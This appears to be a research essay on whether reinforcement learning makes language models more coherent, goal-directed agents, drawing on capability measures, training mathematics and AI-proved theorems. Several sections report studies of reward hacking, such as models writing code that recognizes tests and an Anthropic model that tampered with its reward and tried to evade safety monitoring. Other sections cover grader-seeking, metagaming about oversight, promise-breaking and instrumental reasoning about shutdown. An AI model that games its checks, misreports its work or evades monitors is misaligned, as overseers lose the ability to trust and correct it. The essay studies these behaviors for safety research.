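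METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities have kept growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

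Tests on real office work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A long horizon on tidy software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can manage elsewhere. The models may fall short because they lack knowledge of the workplace, so these comparisons do not show that they lack persistent goals.

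### Why the measures disagree

Longer horizons and greater error-incoherence can go together as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*. By the method that Hägele and colleagues use for software tests, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and its total error is 1 − *p*. This gives the following scores for four imaginary models:

| How often the model succeeds | Average success | Error-incoherence |
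|---|---|---|
| Always on a third of tasks, half the time on a third, never on a third | 50% | 0.17 |
| Always on a third of tasks, half the time on the rest | 67% | 0.50 |
| Nine times in ten on every task | 90% | 0.90 |
| Always on nine tenths of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 0 |

The top row roughly matches METR's description of GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If that model began to succeed half the time on the tasks it had always failed, its horizon would grow and its error-incoherence would triple. The last two rows have the same average success but almost opposite incoherence scores.

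Another, deeper reason for the disagreement is that "coherence" has two meanings, which a commenter on RobertM's critique called relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for a task. The commenter thought Google had less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can now do vastly more.

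Suppose a two-person shop achieves 95% of what its staff could do with perfect coordination, and a company of 10,000 achieves only 40%. The company wastes far more effort but still does the work of 4,000 people, compared with the shop's 1.9. Similarly, a student who learns a theorem well enough to do the exercises but doesn't connect it with anything else becomes better at mathematics but less coherent in the relative sense.

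Everitt and colleagues measure something close to relative coherence, since they divide a model's results by what its own abilities would allow. Preference cycles also concern relative coherence, because each cycle is a loss that a small change could prevent. METR's horizons are closer to absolute coherence. Error-incoherence fits neither meaning well, because it describes only the make-up of the remaining error. In an earlier survey that Hägele and colleagues include in their paper, people rated more intelligent creatures, machines and organizations as less coherent. They were probably thinking of relative coherence, in which case their answers don't conflict with METR's chart.

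A system with low relative coherence can still be dangerous. The same commenter remarked that a young civilization of orcas would be better off living next to a nematode, a simple worm, than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent. What a system can do to its neighbors depends mainly on how much it can orchestrate. Theories of ideal agents, however, are largely about relative coherence, since they describe an agent that never passes up a better option. If AI can gain absolute coherence without gaining much relative coherence, it could cross the research or catastrophe threshold while those theories still predict its behavior badly.

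Another commenter thought that this distinction would soon stop mattering. A model that got better at everything it had been taught, but never learned to combine solutions into new ones, could not solve truly new problems. AI companies want models that can, so they are building systems that stay on course through long chains of reasoning. This is a good reason to expect absolute coherence to keep growing, but relative coherence may not keep pace. Large companies, for example, solve new problems while wasting a great deal of effort.

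Systems made of many agents could widen the gap between what AI can do and how closely it resembles an ideal agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 directs hundreds of other models. Such a group may get more done than any single model, even while its members duplicate work and act in conflict with one another. The tests of preferences and goal-directedness examined single models from 2025 or earlier, so even a perfect score would not show that such a group behaves like one ideal agent.

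## Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning closes the gap

The models in these tests learned much of their ability through imitation, but developers now also rely heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result. Expected utility theory also ranks actions only by their results, so this training might make language models more like ideal agents.

That expectation combines three claims. Training might make a model more capable. It might make the model more goal-directed, so that it puts more of its ability into reaching some aim. Or it might bring the model's choices closer to those of an agent with one consistent utility function. One of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a taxi driver heads determinedly for wherever each passenger wants to go, but no single destination explains all the trips. A faster car would make the driver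 more capable without changing that.

### One step of training

Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem with a known answer. It writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions that scored 1 more probable and the others less probable. This repeats with other problems for hundreds of steps or more.

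The size of each push depends on the advantage, which compares a solution with the rest of its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives it as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r_i* is the reward for solution *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ_r* is the standard deviation of its rewards. (In practice a tiny number added to the bottom prevents division by zero.) If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. The whole solution shares one advantage. A pointless detour on the way to a right answer therefore gets as much credit as the step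 that solved the problem.

If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the reward on the problems that are beyond it. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has about an 8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is below one in 100,000.

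### From imitation toward maximization

A model that trains on reward alone can drift toward a few repetitive answers that happen to score well. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of the starting model. A coefficient, β (beta), sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result under this penalty is

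$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, and *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model succeeds 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of success by *e*⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1 to 99 to roughly 3 to 2.

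| β | Best success rate under the penalty |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With a heavy penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy is still mostly an imitator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks toward zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could give. With no penalty, the best policy gives only top-scoring answers, as would an ideal agent that cared only about the reward.

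Korbak and colleagues think the penalty makes this process less like training an agent and more like updating a belief, with the starting model serving as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends this derivation to rewards a program can check. On this view, even a heavily trained model is a reweighted imitator, which supports the position of the critic of agent foundations. But some developers leave the penalty out, and a low enough β makes an imitator act much like a maximizer on the tasks it was trained on.

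The formula also describes an endpoint that training may not reach. Take an answer that the starting model would give once in 10⁵⁰ tries. With β = 0.005, the best policy would give it almost every time, because *e*²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. Real training would never reach that policy, because the model would never produce the answer and receive the reward.

The formula also doesn't determine what the model will be trying to do. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 0.9% of the time, and 0.1% of the time writes code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected results. Both earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy is honest about 90% of the time and cheats about 10%, a nine-to-one ratio that comes entirely from the starting model.

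The same problem arises with goals. Researchers once rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin as long as the coin stays there. Likewise, a model that pursues only the present task can score exactly as well as one that does the task while waiting for a better opportunity later. Experiments are needed to determine how far ahead a model looks and what it does outside training.

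### New abilities or better odds

If outcome-based training only made a model more reliable at what it could already do, the range of problems it could solve would still come from imitation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that outcome-based training has only this effect. It compares models before and after such training using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Most of the mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and further tests covered programming and problems with images.

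The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more problems than the trained one at 128 attempts. In a separate run, success on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

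A made-up case shows how training can raise the number of problems a model solves in one attempt but lower the number it solves in many. Before training, the model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. Afterwards, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the number it solves rises from about 2 to 50. With 256 attempts per problem, the number it solves at least once falls from about 99 to 50.

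The original models might have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set of grade-school mathematics. The original model got 25 of these problems right, and its reasoning was sound in at least one attempt on 24 of them. The trained model's figure was 23 of 25. The original model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself. Training a model on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did widen the range of problems it could solve.

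Reliability is a significant gain. A researcher who gets the right answer on the first attempt is far more useful than one who gets it somewhere in 256 attempts, unless answers are easy to check. Reliability also lets a model finish longer tasks.

Several later experiments also found new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what data each had been trained on. Pre-training covered arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved first-attempt success but not success within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised success within 128 attempts on those problems and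 on longer ones.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already seen. Zhang and colleagues gave some models very little practice with a new kind of story, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. Reinforcement learning could extend the skill to hard problems if simple examples of the new story made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but not if they made up only 0.1%.

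*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes two things a starting model may lack, the individual steps of a solution and the ability to combine them. In its tests, some small models could perform every step reliably but still didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. This explains much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers so heavily that the models had few new combinations left to learn.

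Developers can also choose problems that keep the model at the edge of its ability. *h1* (2025) reports that models trained on progressively longer chains of grade-school problems beat the original model on still longer chains, even with 128 attempts. Cai and colleagues found each model's limit, gave the model 20 worked solutions to problems near that limit, ran reinforcement learning and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain comes from imitation, since a teacher provided the worked solutions. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

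Reinforcement learning may help agents more than models that only answer questions, because agents can use what they find along the way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model must first find out who the director is. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems, solved 73.

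The trained model solved five questions that the original had never solved and failed one that the original had solved. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, since a fair coin tossed six times gives a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger, at nine questions to one. *KARL* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning let search agents solve problems that the original model had failed 16 times in a row. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 times, so the original may already have been able to solve many of these problems.

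*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the critic some support. It proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards alone may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the starting model. But the worst case may not be typical, and developers who choose problems carefully are trying to avoid it. On balance, outcome-based training can add abilities, mostly by combining skills the model has already learned by imitation.

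### How much of it developers do

Published figures for reinforcement learning's share of training vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts it at about 1.4 million chip-hours for one family of models, or 17% of all computation excluding data preparation. For the versions that reason at length, reinforcement learning used more computation than any stage except pre-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 hours of reinforcement learning out of roughly 53,000 for its released model, or 1.4%. Neither figure covers the leading companies' best models.

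A training stage's share of computation also doesn't measure its influence on the model, since a short final stage can change what a model usually does without adding much to what it knows. Byrnes predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with this training. They could still become much more goal-directed before superintelligence arrives.

### Reward hacking and how far it spreads

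Reward hacking is the most visible sign that a model has learned to get rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple way to produce it. The experimenters altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that only wrong results would pass. A correct solution would fail, but a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the required wrong results. They trained one copy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on these problems and another on a version without the loopholes for comparison.

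A habit of exiting early could be a narrow trick that involves no goal, like the key-collecting habit in the maze experiment. But a model might learn something broader and more worrying, such as "do whatever gets the reward". When training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many other kinds, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested a possible defense against this. Before reinforcement learning, some models trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to hack from generalizing from hacking to being a bad AI overall, but they did not protect the models.

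*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) studies where the hacking comes from. Its task has a test that the model can cheat and a separate check of whether the mathematics is right, which let the researchers count every hack. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the worked examples in earlier training contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which made it more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. The increase fits the formula for the best policy, in which reward multiplies whatever the starting model already does. The formula doesn't explain the spread to other tasks, because nobody rewarded hacking there.

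*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking comes from optimizing an imperfect measure with a capable model, and that better exploration or finer credit for individual steps may not be enough to fix it. If so, hacking should persist as models improve, unless the measures improve too.

In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It was willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand.

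The Hacker-Opus results therefore partly support both sides of the timing dispute. The model's hacking generalized into something that looks much more like an aim than a set of separate tricks, as defenders of agent foundations would expect. But the aim did not extend past the end of the episode. An agent with lasting goals would usually have a reason to protect itself, and this model apparently had none. The researchers also chose the tasks for their flaws, so the experiment shows how heavy reward hacking can affect a model, not the effects of typical training.

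### Working for the grader

A model can seek reward without hacking, and it may behave well for as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as acting on one's beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4 when the user asked for a random odd number.

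Models can distrust such hints, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs directly. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one programming style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the leadership's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap. In other pairs of copies, the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or with a fictional law.

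Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could then finish its task only by using it. Beliefs about the grader affected whether o3 kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

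In terms of expected utility theory, the experiment changes a model's credences and checks whether its choices change as a fixed desire for reward would require. By that standard, reinforcement learning made o3 more like an agent with a particular utility function. The method also passed a check on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack. In one of these, the gap on a programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without the hacking training. The effect was much smaller in a second model trained to hack. Because the first model had a 33-point gap before any hacking training, some sensitivity to graders may be there from the start.

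Models also write about graders in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same stretch of o3's training for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model increasingly speculated about hidden tests and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. In one environment, metagaming rose although the model wrote no more than before, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

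Some findings count against the idea that o3 simply grew more dangerous. It came to think more about rewards over this part of training, but successful reward hacking stayed very rare. In a test about concealing a desire for power, its rate of bad behavior ended up about where it started. The researchers also ran some tests from Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and found no sign of the broadly malicious behavior those tests are designed to detect.

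The results changed again in the later stages of o3's development, improving on one test and worsening on another. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases in the late version to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Both rose in a test that gives a model a reason to do badly on purpose. OpenAI doesn't know whether the first test's results improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing its calculations down.

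Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehavior of current AIs as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly converging on one family of motives, which center on performing well in training and evaluation. The o3 results point in the same direction, but they come from one company's models and from tests with only a few kinds of choice, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of how far it has gone.

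### Instrumental goals

According to an old argument, agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. If reinforcement learning turns language models into such agents, they should show more of this behavior as training proceeds. Comparing a finished reasoning model with a finished chatbot is a poor test of this, since the two usually differ in many ways besides how they were trained.

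Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following a single open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 saved versions. They gave each version the same 76 tasks, covering topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behavior. Another model then judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

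| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The further increase up to step 200 was only six answers, and at that point a second judge agreed with the first 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The fall afterwards is better supported. Between the first stage and the last, 13 answers stopped being instrumental and only three became so, and the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. A larger model in the same family also declined overall. It began at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

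Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may narrow a model's behavior toward the reasoning that earns rewards in mathematics and programming, making open-ended schemes less likely. Another possible explanation is that they cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of space before committing to anything. The tests also record what a model writes about an imaginary situation, and writing out a plan to avoid shutdown doesn't show that the model has a goal that the plan would serve.

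So the most specific prediction of the argument for instrumental goals failed in the one model where researchers could follow it step by step. Hacker-Opus's apparent indifference to its own survival is consistent with that result. Both results make sense if this training teaches models to care about the task they are given. Longer tasks might change that, because self-protection is more useful in a month-long project than in a ten-minute problem.

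### Persistence without better choices

The evidence is thinnest on whether outcome-based training brings a model's choices closer to the ideal, partly because a model can become more consistent without improving. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems a model never solved. A model that goes from sometimes solving a problem to never solving it looks more coherent by the error-incoherence score, even though it has only become worse at the problem.

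In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at individual moves. One of their tasks was FrozenLake, a small grid-crossing game in which they could calculate the exact value of every move. They put a 4-billion-parameter model in the same positions before and after reinforcement learning, sampled 16 moves from each version and compared the moves' average values.

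| | FrozenLake | Programming over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the trained model's moves were better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Original model's success when continuing after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |

In ordinary positions, the trained model made slightly worse choices than the original, but it won more often overall because it was much better at recovering. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose steadily while the quality of single steps declined. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, leaving less opportunity to recover, the trained models' advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

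This is probably because an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it earns the same reward as one that never made it, so training doesn't teach the agent to avoid the mistake. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each FrozenLake move by its exact value, most of the weakness under tight limits went away, but almost no real task has exact values for each move. Varying the number of turns allowed during training also helped. An agent that moves money or deletes records may recover from a mistake too late to prevent harm.

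Soares counts this kind of persistence as wanting, and it makes the agent more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. It also differs from the behavior that a theory of ideal choice predicts, which is making the best move in every position. In this experiment, training on outcomes made a model more capable and more persistent, while its individual choices moved slightly away from the ideal. The model was small, and a training method that also rewarded speed might well give a different result.

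Researchers could test the claim about a single utility function more directly by putting Mazeika and colleagues' questions about preferences to successive versions of one model during reinforcement learning. The answers would show whether circular choices become rarer and whether one utility function predicts behavior across more kinds of task. Researchers could start with the saved versions of OLMo-3. Testing agents that work for days would be more informative, because a stable set of preferences would have time to affect what they do.

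## Whether automating research requires an agent close to the ideal

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis predicted that no AI short of general intelligence would produce useful research. "Automating research is impossible," he wrote in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He thought any system that could contribute new results would already threaten humanity's survival. If he was right, AI cannot spend years as a helpful and harmless research assistant before it becomes dangerous, as many people who accept the timing argument hope it will.

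Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is all or nothing, like a computer's ability to run any program. He thought the language models of 2023 lacked it because they only applied ready-made methods. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name. On his account, training gave the model a method for solving equations, and the model just inserts the new variable name. He argues that inventing a new field of mathematics would require devising methods of a new kind. He thinks a system that couldn't do this would be "not much use", but one that could would also be able to invent ways to deceive people.

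Even this argument doesn't require anything close to an ideal agent. Ruthenis calls general intelligence goal-directed because every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, but he allows the outcome to change from task to task. The general part of a mind can also be weak and often give way to habit, as it does when people aren't concentrating. So even if research requires general intelligence, AI could reach the research threshold with inconsistent preferences and many bad habits.

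### What AI proved in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a roughly 90-year-old problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. About 100 agents then settled a related question about frictionless fluids in some 50 hours. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the frictionless-fluid solution.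 They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The agents also had human ideas to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their version needed an irregular force, and the missing step was to make it smooth. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were applying a particular method to a related problem. Scientific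 American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations.

October's best-known result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods shrink the exponent, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that it must always grow in proportion to *n*. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

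OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

The Riemann hypothesis took much more human work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a proof on November 20 after months of guiding Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so there was no paper for people to read, only 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean community's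 checks covered all four, and the day after the release the community certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. This included a check by a second, independently written checker. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. People can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true before they understand why.

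Most of OpenAI's other results that autumn needed little guidance. Torres cites a count of 377 results in the October release, most of them from a single prompt. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow and Gasarch count 372 major open problems solved, but add that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have tried at least 3,700.

These results are strong evidence against Ruthenis's prediction. He could reply that models have since become generally intelligent, and he did warn that people might not recognize a weak general intelligence. But if they have, general intelligence has been doing useful research for some time without the disaster he thought would probably follow. In 2023, a commenter had already doubted that research would require a general core, arguing that logic, strategy games and language had each seemed to require one until engineers built systems that could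 handle them without it.

These three solutions do not refute Ruthenis's claim about inventing new fields. People had posed all three problems more than 25 years earlier, and none of the solutions shows that AI can start a field by itself.

### Many attempts and one good check

A model can be wrong nearly every time and still be a dependable source of proofs, as long as something picks out the right ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognizes success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

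$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Paired with a checker that reliably recognizes a success, the model would therefore fail less than 1% of the time.

Falling prices make repeated sampling easier every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. They don't apply the figure to sampling, but on that trend the money that buys 500 attempts today would buy 2,000 next year. A model with a 0.25% chance per attempt would then succeed about as often, for the same money, as a model with a 1% chance does today. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the fluid-flow proofs cost several million dollars. At a fourfold annual decline, a $4 million run would cost about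 $1,000 after six years.

Checking each step helps far more than checking only the finished work. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Buzzard's view that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof has hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps with text that only sounds plausible. If a proof has 300 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, only about two in 100 trillion complete proofs would have no mistakes. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries that step again, the model needs about 333 tries across all the steps. Real proofs are harder because a correct step may not help complete the proof.

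An earlier effort on the Riemann hypothesis shows that success doesn't depend only on the number of attempts. A staff member at Anthropic who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while the staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going". This produced a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, but not a proof of the hypothesis.

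### When more attempts don't help

The calculation depends on the checker. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also lets through a small share of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right then depends on how hard the problem is:

| Chance of success per attempt | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | 1% of wrong answers | 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
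| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Making more attempts doesn't improve these figures, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. A checker that is good enough for homework may be useless for a famous open problem, where nearly every attempt is wrong. Lean matters so much to these results because it is close to a perfect checker. A second language model reading the proof would be a much weaker check, especially if it accepted the same mistakes as the first.

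Attempts also have to fail independently. A model might have a 10% chance per attempt on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. Its average success rate would still be 1%, as before, but with 500 attempts at each problem it would solve only one problem in ten. OpenAI's staff asked groups of agents to take different approaches partly to guard against this. Sharing the best ideas among the groups raises the risk again, since they may all follow the same wrong lead.

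Failed proofs waste only computing power, but many real-world failures do more harm. If each attempt at a laboratory procedure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious accident, 500 attempts have a 39% chance of causing at least one. Researchers who can try only once need a model that succeeds on the first attempt.

A proof checker can't choose the question either, because it can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms but not that the theorem matters. For the new 3-SAT algorithm, Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms that the Lean statement is what OpenAI intended. He also calculates that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result overturned an important assumption about how hard 3-SAT becomes as inputs grow, but gave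 programmers nothing they could use. A researcher looking for faster software would have wanted a different theorem, and recognizing that requires knowing the researcher's purpose, which isn't in the proof.

### Whether the whole is more of an agent than its parts

A group of models with a checker searches for actions that bring about a chosen outcome, even if each model mostly writes what a mathematician might write next. The group tries many starting points, drops the attempts that fail and continues until the checker accepts one. By Nate Soares's definition, the group "wants" a proof more clearly than any single model does.

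The group's proofs still come from what the models tend to write. A perfect checker removes wrong proofs but doesn't change how common the correct ones are relative to each other. The formula for penalized reinforcement learning gives the same result as the penalty shrinks toward zero, except that selection doesn't change the models' weights. Checking each step lets the group reach proofs that its members would almost never write in a single attempt.

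But it is still far from an ideal agent. People chose the Navier–Stokes group's target, and the project ended once the group reached it. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the group had consistent preferences about anything else. The staff also made some of the most agent-like decisions, such as moving agents away from less promising problems. If AI took over those decisions, the group would have to plan how to use its own resources, and a theory of goal-directed systems might describe it better.

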